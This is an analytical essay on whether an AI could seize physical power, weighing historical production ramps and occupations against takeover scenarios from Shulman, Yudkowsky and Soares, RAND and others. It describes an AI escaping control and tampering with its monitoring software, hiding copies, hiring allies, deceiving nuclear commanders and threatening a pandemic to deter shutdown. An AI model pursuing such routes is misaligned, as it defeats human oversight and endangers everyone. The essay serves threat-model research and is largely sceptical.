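Inspectors worked out what Tarmiya was for only after the war. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recounts that the first team, in May 1991, noticed a huge electrical supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit Iraq's story that the site had made transformers. At about the same time, an Iraqi engineer defected and described the separation project, and veterans of the Manhattan Project's separation work studied the inspectors' photographs. In late June, a team arrived without warning at a military camp, saw a convoy leaving by the back, and chased and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. Iraq declared the programme on 7 July. The plant's large electrical supply had helped to reveal its purpose,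 but only once inspectors could walk around the site.

The table compares the three programmes. The Iraqi figures for people and money cover the whole nuclear weapons programme, including the centrifuges.

| | Y-12, Oak Ridge | Aum Shinrikyo, biological weapons | Iraq, electromagnetic separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Almost 22,000 operating staff at peak | About a dozen leaders, plus members who often did not know what they were making | About 27,000 on one estimate, 10,000 or more on another |
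| Money | Almost $573 million to the end of 1946 | Part of the millions spent on unconventional weapons | $5–10 billion, including $2–3 billion for Tarmiya |
| Energy | 1.6 billion kWh to July 1945 | Negligible by comparison | On-site substation of 175 megawatts |
| Time | 29 months from first construction to one bomb's worth | 1990 to 1993, with a break | 1982 to 1991 |
| Output | 64 kg of highly enriched uranium | More than 450 tonnes of liquid, apparently harmless | 600 g at 4 per cent |
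| Who noticed | Soviet spies, but not German ones | Neighbours and police, who did not realize what it was | Military planners, who mistook its purpose |
| Sources | Department of Energy, Reed, Wellerstein | Bleek | Davis and Kay, New York Times |

### Waste and secrecy

A wasteful process is harder to hide because it needs more buildings, electricity and supplies for the same output. The producer can keep the plant small by running it for longer, but then observers have longer to find it. Y-12 used 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours over 21 months, an average of about 100 megawatts. An equally wasteful plant running at 10 megawatts would have needed about 18 years to use the same energy.

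How conspicuous a plant is also depends on what surrounds it. Reed found from the records that the Oak Ridge works used about 0.9 per cent of all the electricity generated in the United States in the peak month of August 1945. Kenneth Nichols, a senior Manhattan Project engineer, later wrote that they had used one-seventh, and Reed suspects that he was thinking of the regional power authority's capacity. A wartime economy can hide a load of 1 per cent much more easily than one of 14 per cent.

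The Manhattan Project did stay hidden from most people. At its peak it employed about 130,000, and *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Americans were astonished in August 1945 to learn of a secret operation comparable in size to their car industry. Keeping it secret took hidden budgets, cover stories, strict limits on what each worker knew and more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The Department of Energy says no German spy got into the project, but Soviet spies did, and the information they sent home sped up their country's own bomb. The project's security officers did not know this. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) points out that the project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss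 of information.

An inefficient process can be easier to keep secret than an efficient one. Davis and Kay note that a thousand centrifuges, enough to make material for several bombs a year, are fairly easy to conceal because they are small. But governments control exports of the special materials centrifuges need, and intelligence agencies were already looking for centrifuges. Although Iraq's separators needed far more space and power, their components were not export-controlled and hardly anyone was looking for them.

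That advantage would probably work only once, because inspectors now know the Iraqi case. Thorne, a former inspector, concluded that nobody should rule out a method because it is obsolete, since modern computers and magnets could greatly improve this one if cost didn't matter. An AI might find another neglected method, since it could search old technical literature well, but it would still have to build the larger plant that such methods tend to require.

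*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* centers on the same problem. The post argues that an AI that wanted to kill everyone would first need machines to keep itself running without people, and that an ordinary robot industry would be "visible and attacked before completion". This is why many such scenarios rely on nanotechnology, which an AI might be able to build quickly and out of sight. The post then suggests a route without nanotechnology, in which an AI secretly takes over one country, rules through human puppets, and has robots build more robots there, partly underground. The post's guess is that this might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, and the post acknowledges that hiding it could be difficult.

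The Iraqi case gives this scenario some support. A government hid a programme employing many thousands of people for most of a decade, and foreigners who saw the main plant did not understand it. Tarmiya was eventually bombed, but as part of a war that had begun over Kuwait, so being visible is less likely to lead to being attacked than the post suggests. But Tarmiya was one site with eight working separators. Observers could hardly miss the mines, power stations and chip plants of a second economy the size of the world's, and poor yields would require even more of them. The one-year estimate also looks optimistic, given that Y-12 took 29 months to produce 64 kilograms of uranium with wartime priority. An AI could plan better than the Manhattan Project did, but the post does not explain how it would shorten the construction.

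The argument from visibility is much weaker if people build the robot industry openly for their own reasons. The post makes an exception for a world in which every household already owns a robot. The AI would then have to hide only its intentions, since satellite photographs and electricity records would show nothing unusual. But a company selling robots has owners and competitors, and it could not run a factory as wasteful as Y-12 for long without someone asking why. An AI that relied on people would probably get factories about as efficient as people normally insist on, and would have little need for brute force.

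## Seizing power with what already exists

An AI with plenty of computing power but no machinery would have good reason to start with plans that need skill rather than equipment. Carl Shulman makes this argument in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, using an analogy from computing. A better program can speed up every existing chip, whereas a better chip design does nothing until a factory makes the new chips. Likewise, an AI that is good at hacking can use that skill immediately on systems other people have built, but it would have to wait for a tank factory before it could benefit from being good at designing tanks.

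Shulman thinks an AI that had secretly escaped human control could wait to seize power while people built robots and automated armies for it. But people might discover its escape in the meantime, or replace it with a newer AI that had different goals, so it might act before the robots existed. It would then have to rely on hacking, stolen money, human allies, existing weapons or the threat of a new disease. None of these requires a new industry, but each requires something physical that the AI would lack at first.

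### Computers, money and allies

Shulman starts with intrusion because people control AI systems by means of other software. Programs train the AI, monitor it and limit what it can do online, and an AI that took over the computers it runs on could tamper with all of them. Its makers would go on receiving good results and might not know that they had lost control. Patel compares this to a trick by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, who explained in a lecture how to hide a secret way into a system so that nobody reading its program would see it. (Patel remembers Thompson as having had access to every Unix machine, which goes further than the lecture did.)

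The AI would still need the computers. Shulman admits that the largest server farms are easy to identify, and the people who run them can cut off the electricity. An AI that copied itself elsewhere would need chips there too. In Shulman's example, a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) take up 80 terabytes would need 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold one running copy. The AI could make smaller versions for particular jobs, though they would lose some abilities, and it could keep an idle copy on cheap hard disks. An idle copy would therefore be much easier to hide than a working one.

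Intrusion can also do physical damage. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, destroyed uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while the operators' screens showed normal operation. Some people who expect an AI takeover think it would look more like Stuxnet than like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films that fights humanity with an army of machines. But wrecking a machine takes much less control than using it, and the Stuxnet attackers got no uranium out of Natanz. An AI that wanted to use a power station would need it to keep working for months, among people who could disconnect the AI as soon as they noticed. AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission in 2026, but those intrusions are not evidence about whether an AI could hold physical power.

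Hacking can also bring in money. Shulman's example is North Korea, whose government steals funds from around the world even though its hackers are far less capable than America's or China's. An AI could use stolen money to hire people, including criminals, who needn't know who was paying them. Patel objected that banking is full of delays and that someone has to turn up in person to open an account. Shulman replied that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a national army, but he thought it would make many covert, illegal actions possible.

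The AI would need people to carry out those actions. Someone hired over the internet can rent a warehouse or plug in a computer without special training. If the work depends on tacit process knowledge, the AI has to find people who already have it, and they are more likely to work out what the job is for.

A government could supply most of what hired people couldn't, including land, power stations and an army. Shulman suggested that an AI might approach a country that was falling behind in AI and offer it advanced technology in return for server farms and workers to build robots. Patel doubted that even China or Russia would be foolish enough to agree, though he could imagine an AI pretending to be a human group. Shulman answered that each government would worry that another would accept. The AI could begin with technology whose benefits were easy to check, and could threaten the lives of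 leaders who refused.

Shulman compares the AI to the conquistadors. The small Spanish force that attacked the Aztec empire had better weapons but would have lost on its own, and the overwhelming majority of the fighters on its side were local people who opposed the Aztecs. The Spanish later subjugated those allies too. Patel adds the British East India Company, which spread across India by siding with one kingdom against another. Both cases show that a small outside force can win by joining other people's wars, but not how often this works, since Shulman and Patel picked cases in which the outsiders won. The Spanish could also fight and guard prisoners themselves, whereas an AI in a borrowed server farm would depend on its hosts for every physical act, and they could switch it off until it had somewhere else to run.

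An AI that made its allies stronger would need fewer of them. Shulman recalls that when American forces invaded Iraq, the losses in the first battles were something like 100 to 1 in their favour, and he attributes much of this to accurate weapons. Better software could improve the aim of missiles and aircraft that a country already owns, without any new factory. But the American forces also had trained crews, fuel and control of the air, which software would not provide.

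### Warheads and robots

The most powerful weapons an AI could use already exist. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the others were old American and Russian warheads waiting to be dismantled. The nine countries had deployed 4,012 warheads with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. So fewer than one in five of all warheads was ready to launch at short notice, and nearly all of those were Russian or American.

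The main obstacle to using stored warheads is custody. Someone has to take each one out of a guarded building, transport it and fit it to a missile or an aircraft, and an AI can't do that by breaking into a computer. China has about 620 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda think it has deployed no more than 34 and normally keeps the vast majority apart from their launchers. An AI that controlled every computer in the Chinese missile force would still need soldiers to bring out the stored warheads.

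Warheads on alert are already with their missiles, but launching them takes codes and, in most cases, crews willing to follow the order. Kristensen and Korda report that AI now contributes to many of the systems that command nuclear forces. The systems are too secret for outsiders to know what it does there, but they assume it mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and not with targeting or the authority to launch.

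Upkeep would become a problem for an AI that wanted to keep an arsenal for years. The United States expects to use its Minuteman III missiles until at least 2050, well over a decade longer than it had planned, because their replacement is late. Russia's new Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule. Far more of its test launches have failed than succeeded, and one in 2025 badly damaged the launch site. Even governments with experienced engineers have this much trouble, so an AI would need those engineers to keep working for it.

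An AI might avoid all this by deceiving the people who already control the weapons. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by a RAND team under Michael Vermeer, describes three ways AI could lead to nuclear war, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might deliberately give AI a part in its decisions, an AI might take control without permission if safeguards were weak, or an AI might mislead the people in charge. It could mislead them with false messages about an enemy's intentions or false technical data, such as signals that look like an attack. The danger is greater where leaders are already badly informed. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Korda warns that leaders of authoritarian nuclear states may not receive accurate data in a crisis.

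An AI could start a war through deception, but that would not give it weapons to hold in reserve and bargain with. It also could not easily decide where the missiles went, and some might destroy the power stations and server farms it needed.

Robots far outnumber warheads but are much less useful for seizing power. According to the International Federation of Robotics' press release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, after installing over 600,000 during the year. Most are arms fixed in one place that repeat a single task. A hijacked welding arm could ruin a car or injure someone standing next to it, but it couldn't reach anyone farther away.

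Fewer robots can move around. IFR (2026) puts shipments of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Humanoid robots are still rare. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* reports the federation's count of about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, many of them to collect training data for AI models rather than to do a job. The same article cites a Bank of America forecast of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, so the number an AI could try to hijack may grow quickly. The AI would still have to hack machines made and owned by many different companies, and then find someone to charge and repair them.

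### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

An AI that gained control of some weapons, or of an ally that had them, would face opponents with their own weapons. Shulman suggests that AI could analyse sensor data well enough to find submarines at sea and truck-mounted nuclear missiles. Governments hide these weapons so that an enemy can't destroy them all at once. If an AI found them, its ally could try to destroy them before the opponent fired, in what strategists call a disarming strike.

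Suppose the opponent has 400 separate targets and the attacker fires the same number of shots at each. If the shots succeed or fail independently, the average number of targets left is

survivors = targets × (chance that one shot fails)^(shots per target)

If two shots are fired at each of 400 targets, 4 targets survive when each shot succeeds 90 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 400 = 4), and 36 survive when each succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The table gives the results for other numbers of shots.

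| Chance that each shot succeeds | 1 shot per target | 2 shots | 3 shots | 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 120 | 36 | 11 | 3 |
| 80 per cent | 80 | 16 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 90 per cent | 40 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

In the table, four poor shots per target do slightly better than two good ones, but this brute-force approach takes 1,600 shots instead of 800. If the shots were nuclear warheads, 1,600 would be about three-quarters of all those on high alert in the world, and no single country has that many to spare. The attacker also couldn't make more during the strike, because all the shots would have to arrive within a short time, before the opponent could launch what was left.

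Even four survivors might be too many, since a single missile can carry several warheads. Four is also an average. If each shot succeeds 90 per cent of the time and each target gets two shots, the chance that no target survives is about 2 per cent. For an even chance of destroying all 400 with two shots each, about 96 per cent of shots would need to succeed.

Extra shots also don't help when they fail for the same reason. Suppose the AI is wrong about the location of 20 of the 400 targets. Those 20 survive however many shots it fires at the wrong places. With two shots per target, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, the average number of survivors rises from 4 to about 24, and doubling the number of shots only reduces it to 20. A software flaw shared by all the missiles could have a similar effect.

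The attacker could test a missile or practise finding a submarine, but could never rehearse the whole strike against the real opponent. Workers in the pottery can learn from a bad first batch what to change in the next, but the attacker would have only one attempt. An AI planning such a strike would therefore need weapons that were already very reliable more than it would need a lot of them.

### Threatening instead of winning

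An AI that couldn't defeat its opponents might still deter them from shutting it down. Shulman thinks a disease able to kill most of humanity would be the easiest deterrent to acquire. He expects a biological weapon to depend mainly on scientific skill, whereas nuclear weapons need uranium mines and enrichment plants. If governments discovered that their AI systems had turned against them, the obvious response would be to destroy the server farms. Shulman doubts they would do so once the AI had shown it could kill most of their citizens, which he thinks would give it the bargaining position of a nuclear superpower.

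Patel asked why governments would not accept terrible losses, since the AI was trying to take over anyway. Shulman answered that their leaders would be choosing between certain death now and an uncertain future. They could hope to catch up with the AI, or believe its promises to treat people well, which might be true. The AI could also reward those who cooperated. While the governments hesitated, it would build robots and other infrastructure that could survive without people. Shulman concedes that the threat alone "isn't enough to takeover everything", but thinks it could hold off many of the measures humans would otherwise take.

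The plan needs a weapon that works, even if it doesn't need many factories. Shulman says the Soviet biological weapons programme employed something like 50,000 people but didn't develop very much, which he attributes to the technology of the time. Aum Shinrikyo's hundreds of tonnes of liquid apparently harmed nobody. Shulman expects a much more capable AI to do better, and cites AlphaFold's success with proteins. But AlphaFold's success was on only one research problem, and a weapon can fail at any step after the design.

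The AI would also have to convince governments that the weapon was real. A country can prove that it has nuclear weapons by testing one, and the test does little to help its enemies defend against an attack. But evidence of a new disease would help scientists start working on defenses against it. The AI could withhold the details, but then governments might think it was bluffing.

They might also doubt that it would carry out the threat while it still relied on people for its electricity. The threat could still have some effect, because nuclear states also make threats that would be suicidal to carry out, and their enemies take them seriously. Shulman suggests that an AI might fear destruction less than a government does, since its goals might not depend on the survival of any particular copy. But some copy would have to survive, along with enough equipment to rebuild an industry, which he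 says would be a very large amount with current technology. The threat would therefore be hardest to believe before the AI had that equipment, which is also when it would most need protection.

Governments could act in small steps instead of destroying every server farm at once. They could stop delivering chips, put off repairs at one site or cut the power to another for a day. If the AI threatened to kill most of humanity over a late delivery, the threat would not be very believable, and enough of these steps could leave it unable to build anything.

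If the threat did deter interference for ten years, the AI could tolerate low yields and a slow production ramp in its new factories, but one year would probably be too short. The threat would probably weaken over the years as people prepared medical defences and moved essential services off computers that the AI controlled. Shulman's plan avoids the need for mass production at the start, but the AI still has to learn to produce before the threat stops working.

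### Extinction and surrender

Vermeer's team at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction, a much harder goal than takeover. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and that they did not count the collapse of society unless everyone died. They analysed nuclear war, disease and climate change.

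They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. People live in too many places for the warheads to hit them all, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. They could not decide whether a disease was likely to cause extinction, but they did not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. An AI would therefore have to use human helpers or capable robots to reach communities that had cut themselves off, while the people who maintained its machines were dying.

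The team's clearest threat was the release of powerful greenhouse gases. The passages quoted in The Sociable describe this as a true extinction threat, but the team could not say how AI would be instrumental in it. They also noted that an attacker might combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone.

According to the report, to cause extinction an AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. An AI that only wanted control would not need extinction as a goal, and it could rely on human maintainers as long as people kept working for it. It would still need to control physical systems and win people's cooperation, and the routes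 that use existing equipment are mostly attempts to do those two things.

The Existential Risk Observatory criticized RAND for setting the bar too high. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, overstates how dismissive RAND was of disease and climate by reporting that the team found all three routes highly unlikely. But its main objection is a good one. Conquerors seldom kill everyone, and an AI that had gained control could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with people. One reader answered that RAND had chosen the narrower question on purpose. That is true, but it means the RAND findings are little help in judging how hard a takeover would be.

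The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered, so roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants was enough. That figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting before the raid. More importantly, a German army was already in the Netherlands and could occupy it after the surrender. German bombing killed far more people in Britain, which the army never reached, and Britain did not surrender. The Dutch case therefore supports the claim that a takeover could involve few deaths, but it doesn't show that an AI could take over without an army or a substitute for one.

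Holding on to power could be difficult too. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong beat the United States with old weapons. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars, but that legal, ethical and reputational limits kept them from suppressing the insurgents. He thinks an AI without such limits could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of existing smartphones. That would help it find rebels, but it would still need police, soldiers or robots to stop them. Shulman also mentions an idea from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which people carry devices that an AI can use to kill them remotely. To control the world's population that way, someone would first have to manufacture billions of reliable devices.

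## Commandeered factories and the people who run them

Writing for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that needed more than existing weapons and robots could take over industrial machines people have already built and use them to make better ones, without having to build a factory first. Existing robots could build new robot factories, and existing DNA synthesis laboratories could make the AI's biotechnology, until it no longer needed anything from people. They point out that humans started with no tools and still built an industrial civilization, so a superintelligence that starts with today's industry should have a much easier time.

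They argue partly by analogy with software, where once a computer can do something at all, it can soon do it faster and on a far larger scale than people can. This is true of AI systems because programs can be copied quickly, but copying a factory takes construction, machinery and another production ramp, so the analogy gives no reason to expect a second factory soon after the first. The argument is much stronger when the AI uses a factory that is already running and doesn't change how it operates.

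Suppose an AI bought the pottery through a front company after the six-month ramp. The next morning the workers would make as many good mugs as before, and the AI would not need to know how the woman at the kiln loaded it. In a process with hundreds of steps, a ramp can multiply output many times over, so an AI that bought the factory afterward would gain far more without running any trials.

In Shulman's version, people build the robot industry for the AI, so it does not have to take over factories. They may not know that their computers are under hostile control, but he also told Patel that they might build it for fear of falling behind. A government that is a year or two ahead of its rivals can put off building robot armies that might one day turn on it. Once the rivals catch up, each fears that another will build first, and they may all go ahead even though they would all prefer that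 nobody did. Patel objected that people would surely not give one AI access to every robot. Shulman answered that AI systems would by then have designed the robots' software and could have made it vulnerable from the start. The robots need not be soldiers, since whoever controls a large automated industry can use it to make weapons.

The production ramp is no shorter in this version, but people fund it and carry it out for their own reasons, so the AI needs patience more than manufacturing skill. But its control of the computers would have to go unnoticed while engineers at many competing companies tested the machines and looked for faults.

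### What a running plant needs

A factory loses its know-how when it loses its workers, and it depends on deliveries from outside. An AI that controlled the company's computers would have much more control over some of these inputs than others.

Orders are the part of a factory's work that an AI could control most. Many factories take their production schedules from software, so an AI that broke into it could change what the plant made and where the lorries took it. It couldn't divert much of the output for long, because waiting customers would complain and the accounts would stop adding up. Placing and paying for a large order would attract less attention, and the managers might then expand the plant themselves.

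Suppliers also respond to money, and few would investigate a regular customer who paid on time. They would stop deliveries if the bills went unpaid or a government told them to. Sanctions have kept the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines it wants, even though it can pay, and an AI that openly held a factory could expect much stricter sanctions than China faces.

A shortage of spare parts would take longer to appear. A plant can run for a while on the parts in its storeroom, but it may have machines that only the manufacturer's technicians can repair. Tesla, by contrast, makes almost all the production equipment for its humanoid robot itself, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's December shareholder meeting. An AI that controlled Tesla would therefore control people who could replace the machines.

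A factory that pays its bills gets electricity without any questions. If the power company wanted to cut off the supply, the AI could attack the software that controls the grid, but staff could still open the switches by hand, and only people or robots at the site could stop them.

An AI couldn't make people come to work through software alone, but it could pay them, and good wages and sensible instructions given through human managers might be all it needed. If the workers found out they were working for an AI, though, many might leave, and those who stayed could work badly without anyone being able to prove it. Threats are a poor way to get tacit process knowledge out of people, because whoever makes the threat doesn't know what to ask for.

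How much an AI would lose by taking over a plant depends mostly on whether anyone noticed. If it bought the plant through a front company, it might lose only the purchase price. If it seized the plant openly, it could lose the power supply within hours and the best workers within days, and it would then need force to get them back.

### Factories under occupation

Conquered countries provide the best evidence of what happens when the new owner is an open enemy. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman examined industrial economies under foreign rule, including western Europe under the Nazis, the Ruhr under French and Belgian troops, and eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. He found that conquest had often been profitable, although many scholars thought modern economies were too complex, and their people too nationalistic, for it to be. A conqueror ruthless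 enough to crush resistance could take a large part of a country's output, and holding the country cost much less than that output was worth.

People could keep the factories running even if they disliked the occupier. Workers in an industrial society need wages to buy food, so they can't go without a job for long, and owners wanted their firms to survive. Repression made organized resistance dangerous, and one person's refusal achieved nothing. Liberman also argued that modern transport and communications made repression more efficient.

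In 1923, workers in the Ruhr were able to resist an occupation for eight months because the German government paid them. French and Belgian troops had marched in that January to collect coal and other reparations, and the government told miners and railwaymen not to cooperate. Coal deliveries collapsed at first, but the occupiers brought in their own railway staff. The government gave up in September, by which time the cost of the resistance had helped to destroy the German currency.

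An AI could be as ruthless as any of these occupiers, and with cameras and microphones it could watch workers more closely. But the occupiers in Liberman's cases had soldiers present, and the countries they held had no army able to drive them out. An AI that had seized a few factories would face governments that still had armies and could cut off the site or pay the workers to stay at home. Liberman's findings therefore suggest that an AI that had already won could live off human industry for years without its workers' consent. They give much less support to a plan to seize factories in order to win.

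Occupiers also mostly took goods that people in the conquered country already knew how to make. Frightened workers may keep digging coal, but that is weak evidence that they would solve the problems of a difficult new process.

### Changing what a factory makes

No existing plant makes capable general-purpose robots by the million. An AI that wanted that many would have to convert plants that make other products, and a converted plant loses at least part of the process tuned for its old product.

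The most famous attempt to apply car-making methods to another product is Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, though Ford put up a new building for it. In January 1941, Henry Ford and his manufacturing chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated Aircraft in California, which made the B-24 Liberator. Don Sherman recounts that they thought its procedures were 35 years out of date by car-industry standards. After a night's work, Sorensen proposed a factory that would finish a bomber every hour instead of the planned one a day. Workers began clearing the site in March.

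The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame* dates the first Ford-made B-24 to within 14 months of groundbreaking. Ann Arbor District Library's *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (1987) has the first completed bomber leaving the plant in September 1942, about 18 months after land clearing began. They may be counting different aircraft. The plant reached Sorensen's rate only in April 1944, when it made 453 bombers in 468 working hours, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Getting from the first bomber to the full rate therefore took longer than building the plant and finishing the first bomber.

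Ford was delayed even though it knew more about mass production than almost anyone. Its methods depended on a fixed design, but the army kept changing the aircraft, and each change required expensive work on the assembly line. Ford shaped metal parts with hard steel dies, which made the changes harder, according to the Detroit Historical Society's *Willow Run*, although The Henry Ford also credits the dies with greater precision and a longer life. Workers were difficult to attract because the site was far from Detroit and had little housing. In 1943 critics were calling the plant "Will it Run". It eventually made 8,685 bombers, including 1,893 as kits for assembly elsewhere, but the government drastically cut its order in the autumn of 1944, only months after the plant had reached full speed.

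General Motors was much faster with a simpler product. General Motors (2020) announced on 1 September that it and Ventec Life Systems, a ventilator maker from the Seattle area, had delivered 30,000 ventilators to the American government in 154 days. That is about 1,360 a week, when most ventilator plants made tens a week, according to ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*. The two companies first spoke in March. General Motors brought in its suppliers on 20 March, and within 72 hours they had plans to source every part. Five days later crews began preparing a plant at Kokomo, Indiana, and the first ten ventilators shipped by mid-April.

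Ventec already had a working product and knew how to build it, so General Motors had to scale up an existing process. Nobody had to be forced to take part. The car workers' union supported the project, and Gardner Web's *GM Inks $490 Million Ventilator Contract Under Defense Production Act* notes that the companies were working together voluntarily before the government awarded them a $489 million contract, or about $16,300 a ventilator. When the order was complete, General Motors handed control of the Kokomo operation to Ventec. An AI with a finished design, plenty of money and a cause that people believed in might get similar cooperation. Cooperation would be harder to get for a product whose purpose was difficult to explain.

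### Cars into robots

In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman proposes converting the car industry to make robots. The industry makes over 60 million cars a year, while the robot industry makes hundreds of thousands of machines. He calculates that car factories could make a billion human-sized robots a year if they produced the same total weight in robots. His precedent is the American conversion to military production in the Second World War, which took several years without a superintelligence to help.

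People would do the manual work at first. Shulman observes that factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do, rather than moving their hands. An AI could take over the looking and deciding, and guide an untrained worker using a phone and a headset. He expects that within a year the new robots would do more physical work than people.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez about a similar plan. A company with a superintelligence could buy car factories or partner with them, and pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. The company would make vehicles, mining robots and machine tools as well as humanoid robots. Kokotajlo thinks that the superintelligence would learn to operate robots very quickly, and that producing enough of them would be the greater bottleneck.

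Coaching could make up for a shortage of skilled people, which was one of Willow Run's problems. The plant constantly ran classes for new workers, and a good AI instructor talking each worker through the job should do better. It might also watch experienced workers closely enough to write down some of what they had never told anyone. But coaching would not have solved another of the plant's problems, which was that the army kept changing the bomber.

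Tesla is now attempting a small version of the plan without a superintelligence. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company would stop making the Model S and Model X at Fremont, California, and start building its Optimus humanoid robot there at the end of the year (Vezess, *Befejezi a Model S és a Model X gyártását a Tesla*, 2026). The two models were easy to give up because, together with the Cybertruck, they made up just over 3 per cent of Tesla's car sales in 2025.

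ClubAlfa's *Tesla ends a 14-year Model S and Model X era at Fremont* (2026) reports that the last of these cars left the line in May and that Tesla dismantled the line in 46 days. The Polish report *Tesla zlikwidowała linię Modelu S i X* (2026) describes heavy machines breaking up concrete channels in the floor while workers removed the robots and conveyors. Tesla kept the building and the site but discarded the car line and whatever it had learned about running it. Tesla could learn from its pilot Optimus line at Fremont, but the new line still needed its own production ramp.

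Tesla said on 21 October that it had started production and built its first production-quality robots, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Musk expects reaching that rate to take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer", according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2026). MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports that at the time of the shareholder meeting in early December, Tesla was still bringing the line into operation, and Musk hoped to be making a useful robot at scale around the last quarter of 2027. *Tesla Aktie* (2026), a German preview of that meeting, notes that Tesla had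 not disclosed how many robots it had built.

| | Ford, Willow Run | General Motors and Ventec, Kokomo | Tesla, Fremont |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | B-24 bomber | Ventilator | Optimus humanoid robot |
| Start | Site clearing, March 1941 | First contact, March 2020 | Last cars, May 2026 |
| First output | 14 to 18 months later | About a month later | Announced about five months later |
| Full rate | April 1944, after about three years | Order complete after 154 days | Late 2027 at the earliest, on Musk's estimate |
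| Output | 8,685, including kits | 30,000 | Not disclosed |
| Sources | The Henry Ford, The Washtenaw Voice, Ann Arbor District Library, Sherman | General Motors, ASME | ClubAlfa, ETV Bharat, Asianet Newsable |

The reasons for the slow start matter more to Shulman's proposal than the dates do. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that each robot has about 10,000 parts and that production can go only as fast as the weakest part of the supply chain allows. The hands are the hardest part of the hardware, because they need custom gears and have to last. The Russian report *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) says that the supply of rare-earth magnets from China also limits production. Parts of the design are still changing (cash.ch, *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*, 2026), as they were at Willow Run.

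Weight is therefore a misleading measure of how many robots the car industry could make, because a car plant can handle an enormous tonnage of steel without having any way to make finger joints. Shulman recognized that hands were scarce and attributed this partly to a lack of software good enough to make them worth buying in large numbers. A superintelligence would supply the software, and it might design a better hand or do without fingers for many jobs. It would still have to find out how long the gears lasted, and the magnets would still have to be manufactured. Making a billion robots a year would require building about a thousand lines like Fremont's, each running at the rate Tesla hopes to reach in late 2027 or after.

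Tesla's experience is weaker evidence against Kokotajlo, who already expects scale-up to be the difficult part and assumes a wartime effort directed by superintelligence, whereas Tesla is one car company with many other projects. 易 reports that Tesla also wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks and collect training data. An AI that could already control those robots well could put them straight to work. Still, anyone who allows only months for the conversion has to explain how to avoid the delays that Ford met even with wartime priority and that Tesla is meeting now.

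### Taking the people out

Human workers could withdraw their help, so an AI might want to replace them as soon as it had the robots. General Motors tried to do without human workers in the 1980s to keep up with Japanese competitors. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026) describes the "lights-out" factory, with machines and no people, that General Motors chairman Roger Smith planned at Saginaw, Michigan. The robots could not tell one car model from another, and failed at fitting bumpers and painting. The project went far over budget, and General Motors eventually closed the plant.

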